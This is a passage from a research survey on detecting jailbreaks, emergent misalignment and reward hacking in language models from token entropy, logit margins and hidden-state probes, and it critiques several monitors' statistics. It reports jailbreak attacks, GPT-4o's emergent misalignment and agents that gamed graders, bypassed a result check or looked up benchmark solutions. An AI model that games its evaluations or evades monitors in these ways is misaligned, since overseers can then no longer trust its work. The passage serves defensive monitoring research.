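Park and colleagues tested whether the margin reflects the model's internal state by comparing it with a refusal direction in the hidden states. They computed this direction halfway through the model's layers by subtracting the average hidden state after harmless prompts from the average after harmful ones. A larger compliance margin should go with less movement along this direction, so the expected correlation is negative.

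The correlation was negative in 10 of the 12 combinations, but some of the correlations were weak. Over the first five steps, they were between −0.70 and −0.79 on Llama, but only −0.14 and −0.17 for two of the attacks on Mistral. On Qwen, the correlation was positive under DeepInception and the multi-turn attack. The hidden-state direction still predicted success on Qwen with an AUROC of 0.728 over the whole reply, so the model's activations contained useful information that the word lists did not capture.

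### Stopping a reply after five tokens

The early-stop rule halts a reply if the margin stays at or above zero for the first five tokens, and replaces the rest with a standard refusal. In the invented example, it would halt the successful attack and let the failed one continue. Across the experiment, it cut the attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%.

| Attack | Successes without the rule | Successes with the rule |
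|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 139 of 240 | 8 of 240 |
| GCG | 105 of 240 | 45 of 240 |
| Multi-turn manipulation | 41 of 240 | 41 of 240 |

The rule was very effective against DeepInception. Most of the remaining GCG successes (32 of 45) were on Mistral, where the rule hardly helped. It had no effect against the multi-turn attack on any of the four models.

The rule lets a reply continue if even one of its first five tokens has a negative margin, so all 41 successful multi-turn attacks must have had one. In 29 of them, a brief dip towards refusal exempted the reply from the rule even though its mean margin over the whole reply was positive. Requiring two negative margins in a row would filter out some dips, but it raised the pooled AUROC of crossing time only from 0.784 to 0.791.

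False alarms depend heavily on how a harmless request is phrased. The rule halted none of the plain harmless requests, but it halted 46.0% of those written in the same formats as the attacks. It halted 67% of successful attacks, so much of what it detects is the format. The evaluation of SENTRY, the monitor based on the surprise of a reply's first ten tokens, lacked this control of harmless requests in attack formats.

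The zero halt rate on plain requests is odd, because an ordinary helpful reply should favour compliance throughout, and the rule would then halt it. If the rule was applied as defined, every reply must have had a negative margin within five tokens, although the model was presumably not refusing. One likely cause is that the procedure splits phrases into tokens. "I have to refuse" adds "have" and "to" to the refusal tokens, and ordinary grammar can raise their logits. A negative margin therefore can't always mean that the model favours refusal.

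Park and colleagues also tried a gated rule, which halts a reply only if S(0) was below 6.3 as well. This reduced false halts in attack formats from 46.0% to 12.6%, but attack success fell by only 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. The gated rule thus stops about 43% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

The gate reduced false halts on Mistral only slightly, from 45.6% to 44.4%. Mistral's average S(0) for harmless requests in attack formats was between 3.1 and 5.3, already below the threshold, whereas Qwen's was above 12. A monitor would need a separate threshold for each model, and setting one takes examples of such requests.

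### Why named alternatives can help

In the earlier example where "Sure" had a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens had 0.01 each, suppose that one of the three is "I can't". Swapping the two probabilities turns agreement into refusal but leaves the entropy unchanged. With one token in each list, the margin is

z(Sure) − z(I can't) = ln(0.97 / 0.01) ≈ 4.6

at a temperature of 1, and the swap changes it to −4.6. Temperature is also less of a problem than it is for entropy, because dividing every logit by the same positive number never changes the sign of the margin.

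Taking the difference also cancels any shift that the two lists share. The level of a single list's logits is hard to interpret because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. In a test on 11 of the 12 combinations, the two lists' average logits had a correlation of 0.979. Over the whole reply, the refusal list alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.622 and the compliance list alone with 0.518, while their difference predicted it with 0.787.

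The results don't show that the margin has a large practical advantage over entropy, despite its clear theoretical one. On 60 Llama replies, the mean margin had an AUROC of 0.932 and entropy 0.898, and few of those attacks succeeded. On Qwen under GCG, the margin was close to useless, and entropy also barely differed between successful attacks and harmful requests in general.

The margin also doesn't show how likely the listed words are in absolute terms. If the model is about to write "the", the margin still compares "Sure" with "Sorry", though neither is likely to come next. In an extreme example of a related problem, *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) measured the probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request." after 658 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. None of the rewritten prompts produced a detected refusal, yet the sentence was more likely after the rewritten prompt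 in 99.7% of pairs. On average, its log-probability rose from −24.5 to −8.4, which made it about ten million times more likely but left its probability at only about 0.02%.

### Refusals outside the word lists

A fixed list of refusal and compliance words works only if the model refuses in the expected words. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on models that fill in a masked reply gradually instead of writing from left to right (*Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). Before the model filled in any words, they divided the total probability of refusal words by that of compliance words. A high ratio was meant to indicate a harmful request.

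On LLaDA-8B, replacing the refusal and compliance words with synonyms that the model rarely used lowered the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.796. Chinese prompts caused a bigger failure. The model still refused 73% of harmful requests, but in Chinese. A detector combining the English word ratio with two other signals caught 78.4% of harmful requests in English and 6.0% in Chinese. The ratio's own AUROC fell from 0.937 to 0.796, then recovered to 0.962 when Bach and colleagues built new word lists from the words the model favoured on Chinese prompts. Developers can therefore fix this problem if they anticipate it.

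Their ratio was also inverted on attacks that insert text into the reply. It distinguished plain harmful requests from harmless ones with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90, but scored only 0.15 to 0.49 on these attacks. Refusal words tended to make up a smaller share under attack than on harmless prompts. This fits the idea that missing refusal is a sign of danger, but a monitor that flags a high refusal ratio would miss these attacks. Tracking how the balance changed during generation detected one such attack with an AUROC of 0.98 on Dream-7B, but 0.39 on LLaDA-8B.

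Current models often refuse without stock phrases. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examined refusals that a list of standard openings had missed. Of these, 37% opened by deflecting the request, 26% by pushing back, and 25% with an explicit refusal not on the list, such as "No, I cannot". In another 4.3%, the model began by complying and then refused.

Matching refusal phrases can also overcount refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, while judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally, phrase matching found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. The paper tested written text rather than logits, but a logit margin built from stock phrases would probably make similar errors.

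Developers may also have good reason to train away stock refusal phrases. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on explanations of why a request was harmful, with phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot" removed. The model complied with 71% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 39% when its training data included both the phrase and the explanation. It complied with 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests either way. Its refusals might still contain "illegal" or "dangerous", which are on Park and colleagues' refusal list, but an early-stop rule would need those words to become more likely within five tokens.

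Another option is to give the model a fixed set of answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SelfGrader* that no list of safety words can be complete, so they ask the model to grade a request from 0 to 100. The score is the average grade, weighted by the probability of each number token. They use a second prompt to ask how harmless the request is, and combine the two scores. Without the second prompt, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.91% to 29.26%.

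On Llama-3-8B, SelfGrader reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 9.98% to 0.11%. It grades each request before the model replies, and it let through only 2.51% of attack prompts, although about 90% would have failed without it. It therefore filters harmful requests rather than predicting which ones the model will answer.

### Replies that begin with reasoning

Reading the first few tokens makes sense for ordinary chat models. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) uses first-token probabilities as a low-compute substitute for a whole reply and reports that this works well in practice. But *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sampled replies to harmful requests from two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, and found that the vast majority began with words like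 "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. An early-stop rule based on these tokens would probably halt many of these refusals.

When Yang and colleagues forced the 8-billion-parameter model to start with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. So changing the first token can prevent a breach, even though the token the model would normally write is a weak predictor of one.

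The decision to comply may also come much later than the fifth token. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to estimate refusal throughout the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score stayed high for most of the chain of thought and then fell abruptly in the last tokens. For these models, a monitor would have to keep checking until the reasoning ends.

Sometimes the output logits contain no evidence of refusal. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a pattern of refusal activity often persisted in earlier hidden states when attacks such as GCG suppressed the final refusal signal. If that pattern no longer affects the output, changing the words in the two lists would not recover it.

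### Limited access and breaches without refusals

Computing the margin requires the logits of specific words, which usually rank low. Park and colleagues simulated an interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. At most about 3% of the listed refusal tokens were among them, and the resulting margins barely correlated with the full ones (−0.12 to −0.01). With 200 tokens, the correlation reached 0.47 for the multi-turn attack but only 0.04 for GCG. An interface that returned scores for chosen tokens would be enough to compute the margin.

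Commercial systems may also refuse before the model writes anything. In the tests that compared phrase matching with judges, a separate input classifier blocked 794 of 7,664 prompts to Opus 5, and the model wrote 790 refusals. The model's logits would not help in studying the 794 blocked prompts.

Many policy violations don't involve a choice between "Sure" and "Sorry". A model that exceeds a word limit or an agent that deletes the wrong file may be doing an ordinary task with no reason to refuse. The early-stop rule could make matters worse by halting the compliant replies and letting the others through. Monitoring these failures with a margin would require naming the permitted and forbidden alternatives in advance, which is feasible for a choice between two tools but much harder for open-ended work.

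## Entropy in misaligned models and broken instructions

A model can also break rules when nobody has asked it to. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment*, the paper that named the phenomenon, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. On prompts unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and declared that AI should enslave humans.

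The compliance–refusal margin is of little use here because the user's question is usually harmless, and even a well-behaved model would normally answer it. Misaligned models also sometimes give good answers, so a monitor has to assess each reply individually, even when the model is already known to be misaligned.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) offers an explanation of why the bad behaviour spreads. A model learns to misbehave only on the subject of its training examples when training includes an extra penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of predictions departs from another. But general misalignment fits the training examples better and is more robust to small changes in the model, so ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce it.

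### Misaligned models and a benign control

The conflict hypothesis predicts that such a model will be less certain than the original, while the rival hypothesis predicts that it will misbehave confidently.

*What do Uncertainty Lens tell about Emergent Misalignment?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found significantly higher uncertainty in misaligned models than in the original models. A control model fine-tuned on benign data was similarly uncertain, so the higher uncertainty is not clear evidence of conflict. The paper concludes that the amount of uncertainty has more to do with domain shift (a mismatch between a model's training data and the inputs it receives) than with alignment.

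This is a null result for the level of entropy, and it undermines a simple monitor that compares a model's average entropy with that of its original version. Such a monitor would flag any model fine-tuned on, for example, a company's customer-service records.

Ordinary training can also lower entropy. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured token entropy at successive training stages of Zephyr, an open chat model, on 200 questions. Direct preference optimisation, a common stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, cut the average by 34%, from 1.175 to 0.776. An alarm set at 1.0 would have flagged the average reply before this stage but not after it, even though the risk it was meant to detect had not changed. Developers would have to recalibrate such an alarm after every round of training.

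The benign control also needs scrutiny. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the usual evaluation also classed versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as emergently misaligned after they were fine-tuned on several real, benign datasets. Manual inspection showed that the evaluation was counting several kinds of response that did not fit the definition. If a benign control did misbehave somewhat, its high uncertainty would be weaker evidence that alignment plays no part. The inspection suggests that the scoring is the bigger problem, in which case the control is sound and some replies were wrongly labelled as misaligned.

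### Uncertainty that lasts for several tokens

One difference did remain. The misaligned models had higher lag-1 autocorrelation in their token entropies, meaning that a token with above-average entropy was more likely to be followed by another. For a reply with entropies H(1) to H(n) and mean m, the usual estimate is

r = Σ (H(t) − m)(H(t+1) − m) / Σ (H(t) − m)²

The numerator sums over the n − 1 adjacent pairs and the denominator over all n tokens. A value near 1 means high and low entropies come in long runs, one near 0 means the entropies of neighbouring tokens are unrelated, and a negative one means high and low entropies tend to alternate.

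These two invented replies contain the same eight entropies in a different order:

| Reply | Token entropies (nats) | Mean | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.875 |
| Clustered | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Every value lies 0.4 from the mean, so each adjacent pair adds 0.16 to the numerator if both values are on the same side of the mean and −0.16 if they are on opposite sides. The denominator is 8 × 0.16 = 1.28. In the clustered reply, six pairs are on the same side and one is on opposite sides, which gives 0.80 / 1.28 = 0.625. In the alternating reply, all seven pairs are on opposite sides, which gives −1.12 / 1.28 = −0.875. The two replies have the same mean and peak, so a monitor that used either measure could not distinguish them.

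Autocorrelation also avoids the problem with the average. If fine-tuning raised every token's entropy by the same amount or the same percentage, r would not change. So r can differ between two models that are equally uncertain overall.

The paper interprets the higher autocorrelation as uncertainty about whether to behave well or badly, rather than about wording. This is plausible because a choice between "Sure" and "Certainly" is over after one token and hardly affects what follows, while honest and malicious advice might both remain possible for a whole sentence.

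But runs of high entropy can also have causes unrelated to misalignment. A reply might open with a stock disclaimer and continue with freshly composed text, or contain one difficult calculation in an otherwise routine explanation. The benign control makes it less likely that fine-tuning alone raises autocorrelation, but misaligned models may also structure their replies differently. A more direct test would compare good and bad replies from the same misaligned model, matched for topic and length. These models often behave well, so there should be plenty of both.

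Autocorrelation would be hard to use as an early warning even if the interpretation is right. With n independent values, the estimate typically varies by about 1/√n from sample to sample, which is 0.05 for a 400-token reply but 0.22 for the first 20 tokens. A monitor could easily miss a modest difference until much of the reply was written.

### Abrupt breaks in long conversations

Emergent misalignment changes a model before the conversation starts, but a model can also follow an instruction for several turns and then break it. A student's exploratory experiment followed 26 long dialogues with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In 14 dialogues, the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't". The other 12 were attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. The student recorded hidden states from all 80 layers at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25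 and 30.

The model broke its instructions in 21 dialogues, and 20 of these breaks were abrupt, most often around turn 10. The student had expected a gradual change. But the hidden states were recorded only every five turns, so a change that took three or four turns could look like a sudden jump.

The student described compliance as a high-entropy state and violation as a low-entropy one. Entropy here means how widely the hidden states were scattered, not token entropy. Hidden states can be far apart and still lead to the same confident next token, or close together and lead to an even split between two tokens. The result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the higher token entropy of emergently misaligned models.

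The evidence for scatter is also indirect. It comes from the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. The score was 0.209 for compliant dialogues and 0.606 for broken ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. A high score means the points fall into separate, compact groups, but a low score could describe one tight cluster as well as a broad cloud.

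A more basic problem is that some of the difference between compliance and violation may be a difference between the two tasks. All 12 safety dialogues ended in a violation, so the five dialogues in which the model followed its instructions must all have been about contractions. More than half of the dialogues with violations were about safety.

Breaks were only slightly predictable in advance. At turn 5, hidden states from the last few layers predicted with 71.4% accuracy whether the model would eventually break its instructions. Every safety dialogue broke, so prediction makes sense only for the 14 contraction dialogues, where 71.4% corresponds to 10 correct predictions. Nine of those 14 dialogues broke, so always predicting a break would have been correct nine times, probably only one fewer than the hidden states achieved.

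Two layers chosen from across the model reached 85.7%, or 12 of 14 on the same reasoning. But 80 layers form 3,160 possible pairs, and with so few dialogues, some pair would probably do well by chance.

The student also looked for a rise in variance before the break and found none. Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, and the usual signs are rising variance and rising lag-1 autocorrelation, meaning that successive measurements become more alike. Without rising variance, a monitor has little evidence that an abrupt break is coming, though 26 dialogues from one model are far too few to rule out a signal.

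More encouragingly, hidden states after the two kinds of violation were similar (a score of 0.860). If this holds up, developers could train a detector on harmless violations, such as using a forbidden contraction, and use it to look for dangerous ones. Researchers would first need to compare these hidden states with those from compliant dialogues of equal length, because hidden states late in any long conversation may resemble one another.

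### Confident failures and uncertain failures

More extensive evidence on whether failure raises or lowers entropy comes from wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming, which researchers can collect by the thousands because a computer can mark them automatically. None of the remaining experiments in this section involves a broken rule, but they show how failure can raise entropy in some cases and lower it in others. A monitor for violations could fail for the same reasons.

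*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which a model reaches a wrong answer. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and follows it to the end, which should produce a long stretch of confident text after the decision. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles on an approach and uncertainty builds up throughout the reasoning, which should keep entropy high. An alarm for high entropy would catch persistent uncertainty but could miss committed failures.

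They tested when evidence of failure appears in the reasoning. For each model and benchmark, they trained a simple classifier on ten summaries of uncertainty, including the mean and peak of entropy and of the top-two margin. The summaries covered either an opening of 128 to 2,048 tokens or the whole reasoning. If an opening predicted failure better than the whole, they called the end of that opening the commitment point and classified the failures as committed.

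Of 23 combinations, 14 fell into the committed group and nine into the persistent group. Llama-3.1-8B appeared in both groups, with committed failures on primary-school arithmetic and persistent failures on competition mathematics. So even a monitor tuned to a single model may need different settings for different tasks.

Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 cases, but 14 of those 20 agree more or less by definition. These are the committed cases, where they predicted that an early stretch of the reasoning would do better than the full reasoning, and they used that same comparison to decide which cases were committed. The average advantage was also small, at 0.013 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Separating out committed cases is sensible, but a difference this small would rarely matter to someone running a monitor.

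Committed failures are also hard to catch by asking again, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 sampled answers predicted failure much better than the uncertainty of a single answer. For the three models tested, agreement scored about 0.78 and single-answer uncertainty about 0.42. Combining the two raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045.

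Models are often confident when they make programming errors. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) gives an example in which a model wrote a correct program and a faulty one with similar confidence. The correct program compares every pair of elements in a list, while the faulty one compares only neighbours. Each line of the faulty program is ordinary code, and the mistake is in what the program does as a whole.

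Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 uncertainty measures taken during or after generation and six taken before the first token, on four code models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best of the 17 for each model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.598 and 0.696, and no measure was consistently best. For CodeLlama, one score based on the model's confidence before generation had an AUROC of 0.690 on one benchmark and 0.460 on another. Instruction tuning sometimes made models more certain about failing code without making their certainty a better predictor of correctness.

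### Entropy after the first mistake

Even when failing answers have higher entropy, the rise may come too late to warn of the failure. *ACPO* (Xie, You and colleagues, 2026) paired Qwen3-8B-Base's correct and incorrect solutions to the same competition problems. Two AI models proposed where each incorrect solution first went wrong, and a person checked the location. The paper then matched that location to the corresponding point in a correct solution.

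Average entropy was similar in correct and incorrect solutions before the first error, and clearly higher in the incorrect ones afterwards, as the model continued from a faulty step. The model was therefore about as confident when it made the mistake as it was at the same point in a correct solution.

An average over the whole solution hides this order of events. Suppose entropy is 0.3 nats throughout a correct 1,000-token solution, while an incorrect one has 0.3 nats for the first 400 tokens and 0.5 for the remaining 600. Their averages are 0.30 and 0.42, so a classifier could easily separate the finished solutions, but an entropy monitor could not distinguish them during the first 400 tokens.

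This is the section's clearest demonstration that entropy can detect a failure without giving advance warning, but the evidence is narrow. Xie and colleagues started with 480 solutions to 60 problems, but only eight problems had a usable mix of correct and incorrect solutions. The 91 pairs come from 64 solutions. A mathematical error is also easier to locate than the start of most violations, and a model that knowingly breaks a rule may have no faulty step to recover from.

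High entropy within the reasoning is ambiguous too. *STRIDE* (2026) compared the high-entropy tokens in correct and incorrect solutions and found that the tokens common to both appeared at similar rates, so high entropy did not separate good choices from bad ones. The words themselves were somewhat more informative because correct solutions had more words for deriving and checking results, while incorrect ones had more expressions of uncertainty.

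### The same model in different agent software

The direction can also depend on the software around the model. An agent's harness is the program that gives the model its instructions, runs its tools and controls what the model sees next. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Gemma-4-31B-IT in three harnesses and without one, on questions that combine text and images. They compared average token entropy between runs that ended with correct answers and runs that ended with incorrect ones.

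| Setting | Entropy of incorrect runs |
|---|---|
| One direct reply, no harness | A group of long runs with low entropy |
| OpenCode | A group of long runs with low entropy |
| OpenClaw | Substantial overlap with correct runs |
| ZeroClaw | Higher on average than in correct runs |

An alarm for high entropy would therefore be somewhat useful in ZeroClaw, of little use in OpenClaw and misleading in OpenCode, although all three use the same model. Within OpenCode, the relationship between entropy and correctness also changed direction as the agent made more tool calls. Incorrect runs had their highest entropy at around four calls, but among runs with six or more, the correct ones had higher entropy.

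Zhou and colleagues did not isolate the cause, and the harnesses differ in many ways. Tool results probably contribute. In other tests in the same work, entropy often fell after a tool returned its result, whether the final answer was right or wrong. A result gives the model something definite to repeat or build on, which it can do confidently even if the result is irrelevant. Repetition may also contribute, because entropy falls when a model gets stuck in a loop. For operators, this means that an update to the agent software could reverse the meaning of an alarm even if the model hasn't changed.

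### Fixing the direction in advance

If high entropy signals wrong answers on some problems and low entropy signals them on others, a researcher who picks the direction for each problem after seeing the results can overstate how well a monitor would work. Suppose entropy has an AUROC of 0.70 for finding wrong answers on one problem and 0.30 on another. A monitor has to use the same direction for both, so its average AUROC would be 0.50. Reversing the score on the second problem turns 0.30 into 0.70 and raises the average to 0.70.

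*Token-Level Verification under Controlled Evaluation* (Chi, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. Chi collected 64 solutions to each of several hundred mathematics problems and kept the problems with at least two correct and two incorrect solutions. He then tested how well entropy at the final token distinguished correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem. The table shows median AUROCs when the better direction was chosen for each problem, and the AUROC when the direction was learned from other problems.

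| Model, hard problems | Direction chosen per problem | Same, with shuffled labels | Direction fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.720 | about 0.60 | 0.470 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | about 0.58 | 0.481 |

Final-token entropy was among the best measures when it was scored in whichever direction worked better, but slightly worse than guessing when the direction was fixed. Part of the higher score is an artefact of taking the larger of an AUROC and its reverse, which can never be less than 0.5. Even randomly shuffled labels scored 0.58 to 0.60 this way. Final-token entropy exceeded that baseline by 0.12 on Qwen and 0.17 on Llama, which suggests that it contains some information about each problem, but a monitor can't use that information unless the direction is known in advance.

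Chi illustrates the difficulty with a question about the expected number of primes in 720 rolls of a die. The correct answer, 360, had a final-token entropy of 0.012. A wrong answer of 1,080, which is more than the number of rolls, had 0.008, and another, 480, had 0.341. A high-entropy alarm would catch 480 but miss 1,080, while a low-entropy alarm sensitive enough to catch 1,080 would nearly flag the correct answer too.

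Two of Chi's results may conflict. The direction learned from other problems was right for only 41% to 47% of new ones, which implies that the direction is unpredictable. But Chi also reports "flip rates" of 75.8% for Qwen and 93.8% for Llama. If these are the shares of problems on which the default direction had to be reversed, the direction was fairly consistent, and learning it should have worked better. The 41% to 47% result is still more relevant to a monitor, because it was measured on problems that were not used to choose the direction.

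Measures that used more of the entropy sequence lost less AUROC when the direction was fixed. One method summarised how entropy changed over a whole solution and compared it with known correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem. With a fixed direction, its AUROC was 0.595 on Qwen and 0.597 on Llama, compared with 0.602 and 0.673 with a free direction. These scores are low, and a live monitor would not have the marked solutions to the same problem that the method needs.

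The same caution applies to the AUROCs that Park and colleagues averaged over models and attacks, and to the entropy trends that Nikolenko and colleagues found in harmful prompts. The autocorrelation result for emergent misalignment is at least specific enough to test properly. Researchers could predict in advance that misaligned replies have higher autocorrelation, set a threshold on one group of fine-tuned models, and test both, unchanged, on models trained on different harmful and benign data.

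## Reward hacking: entropy, activations and reasoning effort

Reward hacking is closer to a policy violation than a wrong answer in mathematics, which breaks no rule. A model that hacks its reward gets credit for a task it hasn't done as intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces this behaviour to optimisation pressure, which leads a model to exploit loopholes in an imperfect evaluator instead of becoming more useful.

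*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) cites two real cases of reward hacking. In one, an AI system for writing faster GPU code appeared to achieve a hundredfold speedup by bypassing the check on its results. In the other, coding agents, including Claude Sonnet 4, looked up the solutions to benchmark problems in later versions of the same code.

Reward hacking is a good test for uncertainty signals because cheating can take less work than solving the task honestly. A monitor that responds to signs of struggle could flag an agent that works honestly through thirty difficult steps and miss one that cheats in a single easy step.

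### An agent with an easier grader on offer

Wilhelm and Kao's agent study uses ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent writes some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Wilhelm and Kao added the easy-grader and false-completion moves described earlier.

They fine-tuned Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instructions and the "hack" adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of responses that game the scoring of harmless tasks. They trained the mixed adapters on 5%, 10% or 50% of these examples. The hacking examples did not come from the game, so any cheating in it had to carry over from other tasks.

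While the agent reasons, the monitor uses two signals, token entropy and an activation score between 0 and 1. The score comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the hidden states of the hack adapter from those of the control. Wilhelm and Kao summarise each signal in five numbers: the average, the value at the last token, the average over the late part of the text, and the change and slope towards the end. A logistic regression, which has the same form as a linear probe, then estimates the risk of the agent's next action from these numbers. Some versions of the model also use context, such as the step number, the previous type of action and the reasoning budget (how much the agent may write before acting).

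This model would raise an alarm before the action. But the labels mark every exploit, not only the first in a run, so some alarms may come after the agent has cheated earlier in the run.

### Bad actions and exploits

Wilhelm and Kao predict two events. The first is a "bad action", a broad category that covers 53.0% of Qwen's 7,322 steps. The second is an exploit, an explicit attempt to game the score, which occurs in only 184 steps (2.5%).

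The comparison uses the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold drops until the monitor catches every case. Random ordering scores the base rate, so the table shows each signal's gain over the base rate. The last column gives the share of events caught when the monitor flags the 20% of steps it rates riskiest.

| Event at the next step | Signals | AUROC | Gain over base rate | Caught in top 20% |
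|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad action | Activations | 0.565 | +0.020 | 19.7% |
| Bad action | Entropy | 0.601 | +0.102 | 25.7% |
| Bad action | Activations, entropy and context | 0.667 | +0.164 | 30.6% |
| Exploit | Activations | 0.769 | +0.109 | 67.9% |
| Exploit | Activations and entropy | 0.744 | +0.131 | 61.4% |
| Exploit | Activations, entropy and context | 0.756 | +0.111 | 60.3% |

The activation score is nearly useless for bad actions. When it flags 20% of steps, it catches 19.7% of them, about the same as flagging at random. Entropy does slightly better. Activations are much more informative for exploits. The +0.102 gain raises average precision from 0.530 to 0.632, while the similar +0.109 gain raises it more than fivefold, from 0.025 to 0.134.

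Adding entropy to activations raises the gain in precision–recall area for exploits, but lowers both AUROC and the share of exploits caught at a 20% flag rate. This can happen because precision–recall area depends heavily on the top of the ranking. Entropy probably moved some exploits closer to the top and others further down. The combined model might therefore suit someone who can investigate only a handful of steps.

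The labels give some support for the idea that entropy detects difficulty with the task while activations detect a policy violation. Even the control adapter took bad actions on 42.7% of its steps, with hardly any exploits, so most of its bad actions must have been ordinary failures.

The evidence for such a neat division is thin, though. The main comparison omits entropy alone as a predictor of exploits. The appendix reports it for one setting, the Qwen adapter with 10% hacking examples at one reasoning budget, where its AUROC was 0.800. That is higher than the 0.769 for activations in the pooled data, but it is based on five exploits in about 30 steps, and Wilhelm and Kao list it as the best result for that adapter. This is too little evidence to show that entropy predicts exploits well, and it gives even less reason to conclude that entropy is unrelated to them.

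It is also unclear whether high entropy signals a bad action. Qwen's control adapter had a mean entropy of 0.589, compared with 0.465 for the 50% mix, yet the 50% mix took bad actions on 77.2% of its steps. Falcon's 10% mix also had lower entropy than its control (0.292 against 0.395) and far more bad actions (93.1% against 39.6%). A regression trained on all the adapters together could therefore have learned to associate low entropy with bad actions, which would suggest confident misbehaviour more than struggle. Within the Qwen control adapter, where exploits were rarest, the activation score was the best predictor of bad actions, but its AUROC was only 0.578.

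Task failure in the same game can be easier to forecast. *Goal-Drift Probes* trained linear probes on the hidden states of a Qwen2.5-7B agent in standard ALFWorld and predicted failed runs three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. It still reached at least 0.939 after removing linear information about the step number. But predicting that a whole run will fail is different from predicting that the next action will be bad, and an agent can lose track of its goal without breaking any rule.

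The monitor had a similar limitation in a second environment, a simulated online shop called WebShop, where it predicted purchases better than bad purchases. Using activations and entropy together, it predicted whether Llama was about to buy something with an AUROC of 0.790. For bad purchases, the AUROC was 0.649, with only 12 cases. On Qwen, the figures were 0.648 for any purchase and 0.596 for a bad one.

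### What the alarms would amount to

Flagging the riskiest 20% of Qwen's steps produces 1,464 flags. With activations alone, these include about 125 of the 184 exploits, with nearly eleven false alarms for each exploit found. Adding entropy lowers the number found to about 113. Random flagging would find about 37.

Most of these runs came from models trained at least partly to hack. In the control adapter, about one step in 1,000 was an exploit. If exploits were that rare and recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, only about 0.4% of flags would mark actual exploits.

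Even the 8.5% may flatter the monitor, because exploits were very unevenly spread across the adapters:

| Hacking examples in training | Steps | Bad actions | Easy-grader moves | Mean activation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 2,786 | 42.7% | 0.1% | 0.495 |
| 5% | 609 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 0.816 |
| 10% | 609 | 55.5% | 2.5% | 0.283 |
| 50% | 609 | 77.2% | 22.5% | 0.894 |
| 100% | 2,709 | 60.4% | 1.0% | 0.966 |

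Wilhelm and Kao report an exploit rate of 45.0% for the 50% mix, twice the rate in the table. They appear to have added the rates for two labels, "gameable hack" and "easy grader", which are the same in every adapter and probably mark the same moves. The easy-grader rates alone imply about 184 exploits in total, which matches the prediction data. The summed rates would imply about 368.

On this count, the 50% mix produced about 137 of the 184 exploits, or 74%, in 8% of the steps. A rule that flagged every step from that adapter, and only those steps, would catch more exploits than the activation monitor does, with less than half as many flags. Its AUROC would be about 0.84, compared with the monitor's 0.769. So the pooled results could largely reflect the monitor's ability to tell adapters apart. That ability doesn't help an operator running a single model, who needs to know which of its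 steps are dangerous.

There is some evidence that activations can do this too. In the 50% mix, the activation score predicted exploits with an AUROC of 0.834 at one reasoning budget. This result is based on 39 exploits, and Wilhelm and Kao selected it as the best of several combinations of signal and budget, as with entropy in the 10% mix. It needs to be replicated with the signal and budget chosen beforehand.

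### Why the highest score did not mean the most cheating

Mean activation scores did not consistently track exploit rates. Among the Qwen adapters, the fully hack-trained one had the highest score, 0.966, but chose the easy grader on only 1.0% of its steps. The 10% mix scored below the control but exploited far more often. The hack adapters for Llama and Falcon scored 0.751 and 0.999, but neither produced any exploits. Falcon's control scored 0.075 and had a reported exploit rate of 4.3%.

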